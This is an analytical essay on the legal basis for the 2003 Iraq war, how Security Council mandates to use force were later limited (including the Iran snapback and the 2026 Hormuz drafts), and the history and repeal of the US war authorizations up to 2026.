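Much of the criticism concerns the letters of March 14 and 15, in which Blair's office confirmed his view that Iraq was in further breach. The Inquiry could not tell what specific grounds he had relied on. Blair did not ask for or receive considered advice on the evidence, and neither letter mentions the inspectors' views. The Inquiry thought a committee of senior ministers should have examined the question with formal legal advice and then reported to the Cabinet.

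The report also reflects badly on the Cabinet. Several ministers had read the advice of March 7, but none asked why Goldsmith's view had changed since then. The Inquiry found that he should have given them a written explanation of how Iraq could have failed its final opportunity when most Council members did not agree that it had. Still, it rejected a suggestion by Clare Short, a member of that Cabinet, that the exchange of letters was a "side deal", and it found that ministers had not been misled. It also concluded that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by going to war without the support of a majority of its members. That is a political judgment, but it is in tension with the government's claim to be enforcing the Council's will.

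### Did the Council approve the war afterward?

On May 22, 2003, two months after the invasion, the Council adopted Resolution 1483 by fourteen votes to none, with Syria absent. It recognized the United States and Britain as the occupying powers in Iraq, ended most of the sanctions, and set up a fund through which the occupiers could spend the country's oil revenue. France, Germany and Russia, which had opposed the war, voted in favor. Some supporters of the invasion have argued that the Council thereby approved it.

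This view has some merit. Resolution 687 required the Council to find that Iraq had disarmed before lifting the ban on Iraqi exports. The Council lifted the ban without that finding because the war had changed the government in Baghdad. It also gave the occupiers control over money, with more freedom to spend it than the law of occupation clearly allowed.

In Resolution 1483, the Council did not state that the invasion of Iraq was lawful or praise the states that had carried it out. By contrast, in 1992 it had commended the West African forces in Liberia for their efforts to restore peace. Resolution 1483 called on everyone concerned to obey the Geneva Conventions and the Hague Regulations, which bind every occupying army whether or not it had a right to invade.

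The Namibia opinion helps explain why the Security Council might deal with an occupier without approving of the occupation. The judges told states not to recognize South Africa's rule, but added that non-recognition should not deprive Namibians of the benefits of international cooperation. They also held that a state's responsibility for a territory comes from physical control, whether or not its claim to the territory is legitimate. In May 2003 Iraqis needed food, medicine and a working government, and American and British troops controlled the country. A Council member could vote to regulate the occupation and still think the invasion unlawful.

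In October 2003, the Council adopted Resolution 1511, which authorized a multinational force to take "all necessary measures" for security and stability in Iraq. Under the revival argument, states already had permission to restore peace in the area, so the new mandate would have added little. Governments do seek new mandates for political reasons, and the United States wanted other countries to send troops. Still, the Council did not backdate the authorization to cover the March invasion.

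### The missing weapons

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with British and Australian members, searched Iraq for the weapons that the two governments had gone to war to remove. In the group's main report, delivered in the autumn of 2004, its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program in 1991. By April 2005 Duelfer judged that the search had "gone as far as feasible". American officials later counted about 500 chemical munitions recovered since 2003, but these dated from before 1991 and were too degraded to use.

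These findings do not prove that Iraq had complied with Resolution 1441. Under OP4, Iraq had to give a true account and cooperate fully, and it had obstructed inspectors for years. Its missiles exceeded the permitted range. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. A defender of the war can fairly say that Iraq had breached at least one of its obligations.

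The argument is weak on how serious the breach was, and a trivial breach would not have justified war. The United States and Britain considered Iraq's declaration of December 2002 false chiefly because it denied that Iraq still had prohibited weapons, but that denial was correct. When Blair's office wrote on March 15 that Iraq had made "false statements or omissions", it was relying at least partly on the belief that Iraq still had these weapons, which the Survey Group later disproved.

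The American and British governments have large intelligence services, yet both were wrong about whether Iraq had hidden weapons, which was a question of objective fact. Their mistake counts against the American claim that states can safely judge a breach for themselves because it is an objective fact. Both governments had already moved their armies to the Gulf, which gave them a strong reason not to wait for better evidence. No procedure required them to show their evidence to anyone with the power to refuse them.

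A vote in the Council would have required the sponsors to persuade governments that had less at stake, and those governments could have asked for more time. On March 7, 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years, and the bombing began less than two weeks later. The Council might still have wrongly found a serious breach on the same faulty intelligence, since several governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons.

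## 1992 to 2026: how later UN mandates were limited

The Council continued to authorize force after the Gulf War, but rarely in wording as open as Resolution 678's. Drafters kept the phrase "all necessary means", or the equivalent "all necessary measures", and added some mix of an end date, a stated task, a defined area, scheduled reports and a new vote to extend the mission. Experience in Iraq accounts for some of these limits, but several of the tightest date from the mid-1990s, years before anyone used Resolution 678 to justify the 2003 invasion.

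### Dates, tasks and places

In June 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, France offered to send troops to protect civilians. The Council accepted in Resolution 929 but gave the operation only two months. Five members abstained, and many governments distrusted France because it had armed and supported the Rwandan government, whose forces were taking part in the killing. The two-month limit let the Council use French troops without giving France a lasting role, and the troops left that August.

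In Bosnia, the Council has had to renew its authorization of force regularly. Resolution 1031, adopted in December 1995 after the Dayton peace agreement, authorized a NATO-led force to carry out the agreement's military terms. In it, the Council undertook to review the authorization within a year "with a view to terminating" it. The limit also suited the United States, the largest contributor, because President Clinton had told Americans that the troops would stay for about a year. The Council then extended the mandate by eighteen months and has renewed it about once a year since 1998. A European Union force replaced NATO's in 2004. The end dates haven't kept the mission short, but its supporters must win a vote each time to continue it, whereas under Resolution 678 opponents had to win a vote to end the authorization.

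The Council has also set conditions for ending mandates. In Resolution 940 of July 1994, it authorized a force to remove Haiti's military rulers and to hand over to UN peacekeepers once the Council determined that Haiti had a "secure and stable environment". It did so in January 1995. The end point was clearer than in Resolution 678, although a permanent member could have prolonged the mission by vetoing the determination.

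The two resolutions on the occupation of Iraq combined both methods. Under Resolution 1511 of October 2003, the multinational force's mandate would expire when Iraq completed its transition to an elected government, and the Council would review it within a year. Resolution 1546 of June 2004 kept that end point but set a timetable for an elected government to take office by December 31, 2005. The Council also declared that it would end the mandate earlier if Iraq's government asked, but this would have required another decision, which an American or British veto could have blocked. The Council extended the mandate three times with Iraq's agreement, and it expired on December 31, 2008.

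The Council has also limited some mandates by area. In June 2008, Resolution 1816 let states enter Somalia's territorial waters for six months, with the Somali government's consent, to fight pirates. Indonesia and other coastal states feared this would set a precedent for their own waters, so the Council specified that the permission applied only to Somalia and did not establish customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do.

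In November 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 2803 on Gaza by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It authorized an international stabilization force to use "all necessary measures" for tasks that include disarming armed groups, protecting civilians and training police. The authorization ends on December 31, 2027. The resolution clearly limits how long and where the force can operate, but it gives the Council only loose control. The force works with a Board of Peace chaired by President Trump, and the Council asked the board for a written report only every six months. China and Russia complained that the Council would have little oversight.

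| Resolution | Main task | Area | End | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 (1990) | Implement the Iraq resolutions and restore peace | "In the area" | None | "Regularly informed" |
| 929 (1994) | Protect civilians and displaced people | Rwanda | Two months | First within fifteen days |
| 1031 (1995) | Carry out the military terms of a peace agreement | Bosnia | Review within a year | Monthly |
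| 1511 (2003) | Security and stability | Iraq | End of the political transition | At least every six months |
| 1546 (2004) | Security and stability | Iraq | End of the transition, or earlier at Iraq's request | Quarterly |
| 2803 (2025) | Disarm armed groups and secure the territory | Gaza | December 31, 2027 | Every six months |

Local circumstances can explain the limits on each of the Rwandan, Bosnian, Haitian and Somali mandates. The limits in Resolutions 1511 and 1546 did result from events in Iraq, but mainly because governments that had opposed the invasion wanted the occupation to end.

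The revival dispute probably had more influence on resolutions that did not authorize force. When the Council imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea in 2006, it required further decisions before any additional measures and specified that it was acting under Article 41, which excludes armed force. In March of that year, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had said that the pressure on Iran gave him déjà vu about Iraq. The long embargo on Iraq also seems to have affected later sanctions. In May 2000, while the United States and Britain were still blocking an end to that embargo, the Council limited an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to twelve months.

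### What became of the 1990 permission

The Security Council has never formally ended the authorization of force in paragraph 2 of Resolution 678. It did end its earlier wartime authorizations for Bosnia, listing them by number in Resolution 1031 and terminating them. For Iraq, it ended the related obligations one at a time but left the authorization in place.

The Security Council closed the weapons inspectorate, UNMOVIC, in June 2007. In December 2010 it lifted the special bans on weapons programs that it had imposed in Resolution 687. In June 2013 it ended the 1991 demands concerning missing people and stolen property, citing the relevant paragraphs of Resolution 686, and moved the search for them to a political process outside Chapter VII. The compensation commission closed in February 2022, after Iraq had paid $52.4 billion.

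Almost no version of the revival argument would still work after these changes. Goldsmith's version depended on Iraq's special duty to disarm under the ceasefire, which the Council has since lifted. Fry thought the permission had never lapsed because Iraq had not met the demands of March 1991, but the Council has since withdrawn the demands he relied on most. Only Yoo's rule about open-ended authorizations would keep the permission in force, and it would do the same for the one for Korea. Governments don't act as if they could use either. When the United States began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria in September 2014, it told the UN that it was defending Iraq at Iraq's request, under Article 51.

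### A revival clause written on purpose

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from UN sanctions. The other parties to the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were the five permanent members and Germany. The Western governments needed a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, and they expected that Russia or China might veto new ones. The Council therefore included a revival procedure, the snapback, in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), from an organization that monitors the Council's work, explains the steps:

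1. A participant in the deal takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the participant notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", and a thirty-day period begins.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
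4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution within the thirty days, the old sanctions return automatically.

Because members vote on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief, a permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the draft, and permanent members that oppose the sanctions cannot block their return. This is the reverse veto again, but this time Russia and China knowingly accepted it.

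The snapback also settles a question that divided London and Washington in 2003, who could determine a breach, by letting a single participant allege one. American lawyers had claimed a similar power over Iraq, but here the Council granted it expressly and for one agreement, and its use restores only sanctions, not a permission to use force. The snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on October 18, 2025.

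Even so, governments argued over who could use the snapback. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to trigger it in August 2020. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant, giving it a "fixed right" that leaving the deal had not affected. Most other Council members rejected this argument, and the sanctions were not reimposed.

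France, Germany and Britain, which had remained in the deal, notified the Council on August 28, 2025. By then Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, and had suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to extend Resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They also wanted to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency and the resolution would expire, so an end date can encourage governments to use a power they are about to lose.

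South Korea, as Council president, submitted the required draft. On September 19 it received four votes in favor and nine against, with two abstentions, so no veto was needed to defeat it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain's representative argued that the procedure required only a participant's notification. Russia and China then proposed extending the resolution by six months. That draft failed by the same vote on September 26, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

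The sanctions returned on September 27. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the ambassadors of China, Iran and Russia argue that the three European governments had no standing to trigger the snapback, because those governments had stopped carrying out their own side of the deal and had not exhausted the dispute procedure (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025). If they are right, Resolution 2231 expired on October 18 and the sanctions ended with it.

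The argument about standing has a respectable basis in the Namibia opinion of 1971, where the International Court of Justice accepted that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. The European governments had also begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. But they had never left the deal, and the Council held the vote that the clause prescribes, so their case seems stronger. UN staff acted on it. In *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*, DiCarlo (2025) told members that the sanctions had been "re-applied" and that the UN had restored the list of sanctioned people and companies. She also acknowledged that several governments rejected the whole process.

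Their refusal has had practical effects. The restored sanctions committee has no chair, according to The National (2026), and members have had to vote on whether they could discuss the subject, according to a 2026 United Nations transcript. The snapback also brought back a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the Council must agree on the experts by consensus, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The Council never agreed, so the panel had no members for a year.

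On September 17, 2026, the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the Iran sanctions panel, which had nine days left. Eleven members voted in favor, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, the Russian delegation said the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the panel would have exposed prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners.

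The sanctions are still in force, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). They continue unless the Council votes to end them, and Western members can veto that. The experts' mandate, however, would end unless the Council voted to renew it. Russia and China vetoed the renewal, so the Council no longer has experts monitoring the sanctions.

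### The Strait of Hormuz drafts

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran attacked Gulf states that host American bases and blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On March 11 the Council condemned the Iranian attacks and the interference with shipping, with Russia and China abstaining. Bahrain then asked the Council to authorize states to reopen the strait by force.

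Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) follows Bahrain's draft through six revisions. The first version, circulated on March 21, cited Chapter VII and authorized states, alone or in voluntary naval partnerships, to use all necessary means "in and around" the strait to protect ships in transit and to "repress, neutralise, and deter" attempts to obstruct them. It defined the task and the area more precisely than Resolution 678 had. But the authorization was just as open-ended in duration, since it would have lasted until the Council decided otherwise. This would have given the United States a reverse veto, the power to block any decision to end the authorization.

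| Version | Legal basis | Area | Duration | Permitted means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Chapter VII | In and around the strait | Until the Council decides otherwise | All necessary means |
| Third revision | Chapter VII not cited | The strait, the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman | No end date | Force still authorized |
| April 2 | Chapter VII not cited | The strait and adjacent waters | At least six months | "All defensive means necessary" |
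| April 6 | Chapter VII not cited | The strait | No authorization to limit | States "strongly" encouraged to coordinate defensive efforts |

China and Russia objected to Chapter VII as the draft's legal basis, and Bahrain removed the reference to it in the third revision. China and Russia were right that the deletion did not meet their objection, because the draft still declared Iran's actions a threat to international peace and still authorized force. A Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post described the language as "effectively authorizing force".

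Members complained that the mandate was too broad, so in the fourth revision Bahrain confined it to the strait and adjacent waters. Britain asked about a time limit, and Bahrain also added a period of "at least six months". This was an odd sunset clause, because a minimum term does not make clear when the permission would end.

France, supported by Greece, wanted the draft to permit only defensive action. It broke silence, meaning it objected during the set period after which a draft becomes final if no one protests. China and Russia had already done so twice. Bahrain then accepted French wording that permitted "all defensive means necessary". This satisfied France but not China, which on April 3 still opposed authorizing any force, according to Reuters (2026).

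Bahrain removed the authorization from the last version. The text instead "strongly encourages" states to coordinate efforts that are "defensive in nature, commensurate to the circumstances", including escorts for merchant ships. A safeguard taken from the Somali piracy resolution affirms that the text applies only to this strait and creates no customary law. Bahrain also dropped the six-month limit because there was no longer an authorization to restrict.

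On April 7, eleven members voted for the draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it. China and Russia said that governments could read it as legitimizing force without clear limits, and that it ignored the American and Israeli attacks that had started the crisis. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called it a "dangerous precedent for international law" (Interfax, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Iran's ambassador warned of "dangerously broad and abusive interpretation" (Agence France-Presse, *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

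The two governments explained their vetoes again on April 16, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). Russia argued that vague criteria "left ample room for interpretation", and its one example was the broad reading of the 2011 mandate to protect civilians in Libya. China said that the Council must not provide "a veneer of legitimacy for unauthorized military operations". Neither mentioned Iraq. The first draft's open-ended wording makes Resolution 678 an obvious comparison, but the speeches give no evidence that the argument of 2003 decided these votes.

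Russia and China's objection fits the first draft much better than the last. The April 6 text did not authorize anyone to attack Iran. But it encouraged naval operations by interested states while one of them was already bombing Iran, and the United States could have cited it as political support. Russia and China also thought the Council should not blame only Iran, and no redrafting could remove that objection.

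After the veto, the United States still relied on the legal argument it was already using. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, said after the vote the result did not restrict American action in self-defense or in defense of allies. The Gulf states likewise cited Article 51 in the Assembly and announced that they would submit a new draft.

That draft appeared in early May. In a May 5 statement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *The United States Proposes a UN Security Council Resolution* (2026), the State Department accused Iran of laying mines and trying to charge ships tolls. Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates supported the text, according to Global Issues' *Bahrain and US float Security Council resolution on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). As of May 7, the sponsors had circulated it but not put it to a vote. The war was still unresolved in September.

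The May draft restored Chapter VII but avoided explicit permission to use force, Marine Link reports. In one respect this is less careful than the vetoed text. A resolution that cites Chapter VII, finds a threat to peace and condemns ceasefire violations, but does not specify what states may do about them, has much the same gap as Resolution 1441. In the April debate, Liechtenstein had asked drafters to specify which chapter the Council was acting under and to include suitable limits of time and place.

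### The cost of tight limits

A mandate that needs renewal gives every permanent member a regular chance to end it, for any reason. In June 2002, the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN police mission in Bosnia and the authorization for the NATO-led force there. It wanted American peacekeepers to be immune from the new International Criminal Court, though it had no objection to either operation. The Council kept both mandates going with short extensions until members agreed on a compromise in July.

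The UN had stationed about a thousand peacekeepers in Macedonia to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading. In February 1999, weeks after Macedonia recognized Taiwan, China vetoed the mission's renewal on the stated ground that the country was stable. The mission ended a month before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

Council members can also demand concessions in return for renewing a mandate. Russia and China agreed to extend the Bosnian mandate in 2021 only after the sponsors removed references to the international official who oversees the peace agreement. The force continued to operate, but the removal weakened the official's standing.

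The effect of a lapse depends largely on whether the operation has another legal basis. The permission to pursue pirates into Somali waters ended in March 2022 because Somalia no longer wanted it, and Somalia could still invite foreign navies in. Bosnia had accepted foreign troops in the peace agreement. Such consent is unlikely when the mandate is directed against the government, as it was in Iraq in 1990. An end date might have forced the coalition there to choose between attacking early and losing its permission.

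The Hormuz vote is weaker evidence against limits than it first appears. Bahrain's concessions did not produce a usable mandate, but China and Russia had opposed the broad version from the start, so keeping that version would not have helped. The limits did win over France, which also had a veto.

Caron, who described the reverse veto in 1993, suggested changing the voting rule instead. The Council could specify in a resolution how many votes would end it, setting aside the veto in advance. The permanent members accepted a special voting procedure of this sort for Iran in 2015, when all five wanted the nuclear deal. They would find it harder to accept one for a war, because the states doing the fighting would give up their power to decide when the permission ended.

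## 1991 to 2025: the American war statutes on Iraq and terrorism

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress has not done so since World War II. Instead, it passes an Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), a statute that permits the president to fight. It passed AUMFs in 1991, 2001 and 2002, none with an end date. Presidents used each one for purposes that many members who voted for it had probably not expected. Congress has ways to end an authorization that are not available to the Security Council, yet it took 34 years to repeal the 1991 statute and has not repealed the 2001 one.

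### A statute tied to Resolution 678

On January 12, 1991, three days before the deadline in Resolution 678, Congress authorized war with Iraq by votes of 250 to 183 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate. The statute let President George H. W. Bush use force "pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution 678" to implement eleven resolutions, from 660 to 677. Congress listed them by number, which made clear which resolutions after 660 counted. Congress also left out the Council's second purpose, restoring peace and security in the area.

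In October 2002, the Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless advised that this statute still permitted a war to disarm Iraq. It reasoned that by writing "pursuant to" Resolution 678, Congress had adopted both of the Council's purposes, and with them the ceasefire terms of April 1991. On this reading, the president could decide that Iraq needed a new government. But if Congress had meant to cover any resolution the Council might adopt, it would have had no reason to list eleven by number.

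The office's best evidence was a December 1991 declaration by the same Congress that it supported "all necessary means" to achieve the goals of Resolution 687, and that this was consistent with the January statute. The office conceded that such declarations have no legal force, but they do show what members thought at the time. In 1999 Congress required the president to report on Iraq every 90 days instead of every 60, and the office took this as a sign that the permission for war was still in force. This evidence is weaker, because reducing a reporting requirement is not an obvious way to reaffirm that permission.

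The statute also required the president to certify, before using force, that diplomacy had failed. Bush did so on January 16, 1991. The office thought this one certificate also covered the air strikes of 1993, 1996 and 1998, so Congress's main safeguard was used only once.

### "The continuing threat posed by Iraq"

A week before that opinion, President George W. Bush had signed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002* (2002). It let him use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" to defend the country against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" and to enforce all relevant Council resolutions on Iraq. He had to tell Congress within 48 hours of using force that peaceful means would not be enough, and report to it at least every 60 days. The statute includes no test for determining when the threat has ended.

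Congress joined the two purposes with "and". Yoo's memo of October 21 on the statute, *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002* (2002), described them as "either" one "or" the other. That is a natural way to read a list of purposes, but it meant that the permission to defend against a threat could continue after the Council had lifted Iraq's special obligations.

American forces removed Saddam Hussein in 2003 and left Iraq in December 2011. Late that year, the Senate voted 67 to 30 against an amendment to repeal the statute, according to The National Interest's *A Tale of Two AUMFs*. In a July 2014 letter quoted by Lawfare, Susan Rice, President Barack Obama's national security adviser, asked the House to repeal the statute because it was "no longer used for any U.S. government activities". Lawfare's *Huh?* reports that Howard McKeon, the Republican chairman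 of the House Armed Services Committee, criticized her for asking.

Two months later, the administration was using the 2002 AUMF against the Islamic State group, which had captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June. The administration had first bombed the group under the president's constitutional powers and then turned to the statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Action Against the Islamic State*. In a letter to Congress on September 23, Obama cited both the 2001 and the 2002 AUMFs (White House, 2014). Government lawyers later held that the Iraq statute also authorized force against the group in Syria in some circumstances.

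On January 2, 2020, an American drone strike in Iraq killed Qassem Soleimani, commander of the Qods Force, the part of Iran's military that supports militias abroad. The Office of Legal Counsel's *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020) gives the legal reasoning, with many passages blacked out. The office advised that the president could have acted on his constitutional authority alone but could also rely on the 2002 AUMF. It argued that the government had long read the statute to cover "terrorist threats emanating from Iraq", including threats from militias, and that Soleimani directed such militias.

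Under this reading, "Iraq" meant a place rather than a government, and a statute about Saddam Hussein could apply to an Iranian general traveling through the country. The preamble gives the office some support, because it mentions al-Qaeda members in Iraq and the American policy of promoting a democratic government there. Most of it, however, concerns the conduct of a government the United States had overthrown almost seventeen years earlier. In a letter to the attorney general, the Democratic senator Dick Durbin wrote that bipartisan majorities in both houses had rejected applying the statute to Iran.

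A president who can fit a new operation under an old AUMF can also argue that the operation may continue past 60 days. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress permits them to stay. Congress declared in the 2002 AUMF that the statute gave such permission.

### "Associated forces"

Congress passed the 2001 AUMF on September 14, three days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. It permits "all necessary and appropriate force" against those the president "determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or harbored those who did. In *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (2026), the American law professor Jack Goldsmith cites the House debate and writes that many members thought they were permitting force only against people with an actual link to September 11.

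The statute doesn't contain the phrase "associated forces". Government lawyers took the idea from the law of war, under which a country that joins one side of a war becomes a co-belligerent and the other side may attack it. They applied this to armed groups. The Congressional Research Service sets out how the reasoning reached the Islamic State:

1. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks, so the statute covers it.
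2. An organized armed group that joins al-Qaeda's fight against the United States is an associated force, and the statute covers it too.
3. In 2004 the government decided that al-Qaeda in Iraq was either part of al-Qaeda or an associated force.
4. That group later became the Islamic State. Neither its new name nor its split from al-Qaeda removed the president's authority to fight it.

The last step is the hardest to accept, because the statute had covered the group through its link to al-Qaeda, and that link was gone. Still, the government's position isn't absurd. American forces had fought the group and its predecessor for years, and it would be strange if a quarrel between two enemies ended the permission to fight one of them. But on this reasoning, a group covered because of its allies can stay covered forever, even after breaking with them, and its own offshoots may be covered too.

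The government's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for 2019 lists eight entries under the statute: al-Qaeda, the Taliban, affiliated groups in Afghanistan that the public report does not name, al-Qaeda's branches in Yemen, North Africa and Syria, al-Shabaab in Somalia, and the Islamic State. American forces attacked all but the North African branch that year. According to Bomboy (2026) in *Looking Back*, a 2021 Brown University study counted at least 22 countries where presidents had acted under the statute.

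According to the same government report, a group does not fall under the statute just because it commits terrorist acts. Senior officials must examine its links to al-Qaeda or the Taliban and its part in the fighting. These tests are sensible, but the officials who want to use force also decide whether a group meets them, and Congress may learn of the result late. In 2017, American troops in Niger fought Islamic State affiliates that no one had publicly said the statute covered. The International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, writes that the administration claimed the statute's authority only afterward. Congress responded by requiring a list of covered groups and countries every six months. The list helps Congress follow the war but does not give it a vote on each addition.

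| Statute | What Congress named | Later use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Eleven resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait | Part of the legal case in 2002 for disarming Iraq | Ended December 2025 |
| 2001 | Those behind the September 11 attacks and those who harbored them | Eight groups or sets of groups by 2019 | In force |
| 2002 | "The continuing threat posed by Iraq" | The Islamic State from 2014, an Iranian general in 2020 | Ended December 2025 |

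### Why repeal took until 2025

Soleimani's killing gave the campaign for repeal a clear example of misuse. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) traces the attempts that followed the Senate's refusal of 2011:

- **2019:** The House added repeal of the 2002 AUMF to the annual defense bill, but the final version left it out.
- **2020:** After the strike on Soleimani, the House passed a separate repeal bill. President Trump opposed it and the Republican Senate never took it up.
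- **2021 and 2022:** The House voted for repeal again.
- **2023:** The Senate passed a bill to repeal both Iraq statutes, after a vote of 68 to 27 to advance it, but the bill did not become law.
- **2025:** Both houses put the repeal of both statutes in their versions of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, and Trump signed the final bill on December 18.

JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) points out that the House voted for repeal in 2021 and the Senate in 2023, in different Congresses. A bill not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress dies, so supporters had to start again.

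In September 2025 the House passed its defense bill by 231 votes to 196, according to *House Passes Defense Spending Bill that Includes Repeal of Iraq Wars Authorizations*. On October 9 the Senate accepted a repeal amendment from Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, by unanimous consent, that is, without a vote because no senator objected. (ASIL gives a vote of 77 to 20, probably the vote on the whole bill.) In December members voted on the entire 3,086-page bill, which repealed each statute in one sentence.

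Repeal had supporters in both parties. FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, argued that the 2002 AUMF invited further abuse, that the president could defend the country against a sudden attack without it, and that no current operation depended on it. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* argued that both statutes had achieved their purposes long ago. After the signing, the Office of Rep. Chip Roy (2025) said that Roy, a Republican sponsor, wanted Congress to take back its responsibility for starting and ending wars.

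Opponents of repeal mostly defended the statutes as a reserve power. In 2023 Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, argued that Iran wanted to push American troops out of Iraq and Syria and that Congress should not make this easier. He had a point, because the 2002 AUMF had given presidents an extra legal basis for acting against armed groups in Iraq. But Congress could have voted specifically on whether to permit force against Iran's militias, and a president has little reason to ask for such a vote when an existing statute can be used instead.

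The argument that nobody needed the statutes was probably the main reason the repeal passed, and it also explains why the repeal changed so little. American forces went on fighting the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria under the 2001 AUMF, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. Task & Purpose, a military news site, predicted that the practical effect would be "Nothing". Still, Congress had not repealed a war authorization since 1971, when it ended the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which had authorized the Vietnam War. FCNL (2026) called the repeal "a huge win to prevent further abuse".

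### The president's veto and the Council's

Congress can repeal an AUMF by ordinary law, but if the president vetoes the repeal, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The 1991 AUMF passed the Senate with 52 votes. With all members voting, repealing it over a veto would have taken 67 votes in the Senate, and a president could have kept it in force with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

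The president's veto works much like the reverse veto in the Security Council, because in both places the government that uses an authorization can block its repeal. In 2020, both houses passed a related measure to stop hostilities against Iran that Congress had not approved. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate's 49 to 44 vote to override fell short of the required two-thirds.

The president's veto is weaker than a permanent member's, however, because Congress can override it and the Council has no procedure for overriding a veto. Presidents also leave office and may change their minds. Trump had threatened to veto repeal in his first term but made no public comment when he signed it in his second. It no doubt helped that supporters had put the repeal in a defense bill he wanted. Congress also pays for the army, and the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in its opinion on Soleimani that a president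 cannot sustain a war without that money. The Council had no such financial control over the coalition of 1991.

American courts offer another, limited check. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the 2001 AUMF did not permit indefinite detention for interrogation, and that an American citizen whom the military held as an enemy could challenge the reasons for the detention before a neutral decision-maker. In 2006 it rejected the president's military tribunals at Guantanamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. But judges have generally refused to hear suits over whether a president may go to war.

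The War Powers Resolution let Congress end unauthorized hostilities by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision undercut that power. In June 2026 both houses passed a resolution against the war with Iran, by 50 votes to 48 in the Senate. The measure was symbolic, and the White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

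### The 2001 statute after the repeal

The 2001 AUMF was still in force in September 2026. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to repeal it in December 2025, but Bomboy reports that the bill has not advanced in the House. The government still cites the statute as its authority to detain prisoners at Guantanamo Bay and to fight the Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

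The White House also cited the 2001 AUMF for strikes on two Islamic State sites in Nigeria on December 25, 2025, though not consistently. The summary of its report for that year lists Nigeria among the places where the president used force under his constitutional powers, but the report later places the same strikes under the AUMF. It also lists "No change" in the statute's scope, which is possible because Congress set no geographical limit.

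The government doesn't seem to have publicly added any new group in 2026, and it did not use the statute for that year's largest war, against Iran. Trump relied on his constitutional authority as commander in chief in his letter to Congress, which Olivia Manes published at Lawfare.

Lawyers disagree about how much the statute still matters. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that successive administrations have stretched it "beyond any reasonable interpretation" to fight a worldwide war with no end in sight. Jack Goldsmith thinks the statute is no longer very important because the United States now holds few prisoners, some terrorist threats have faded, and presidents have developed broad constitutional theories that can replace it. He adds that Congress has quietly approved the war on terrorist groups through other measures.

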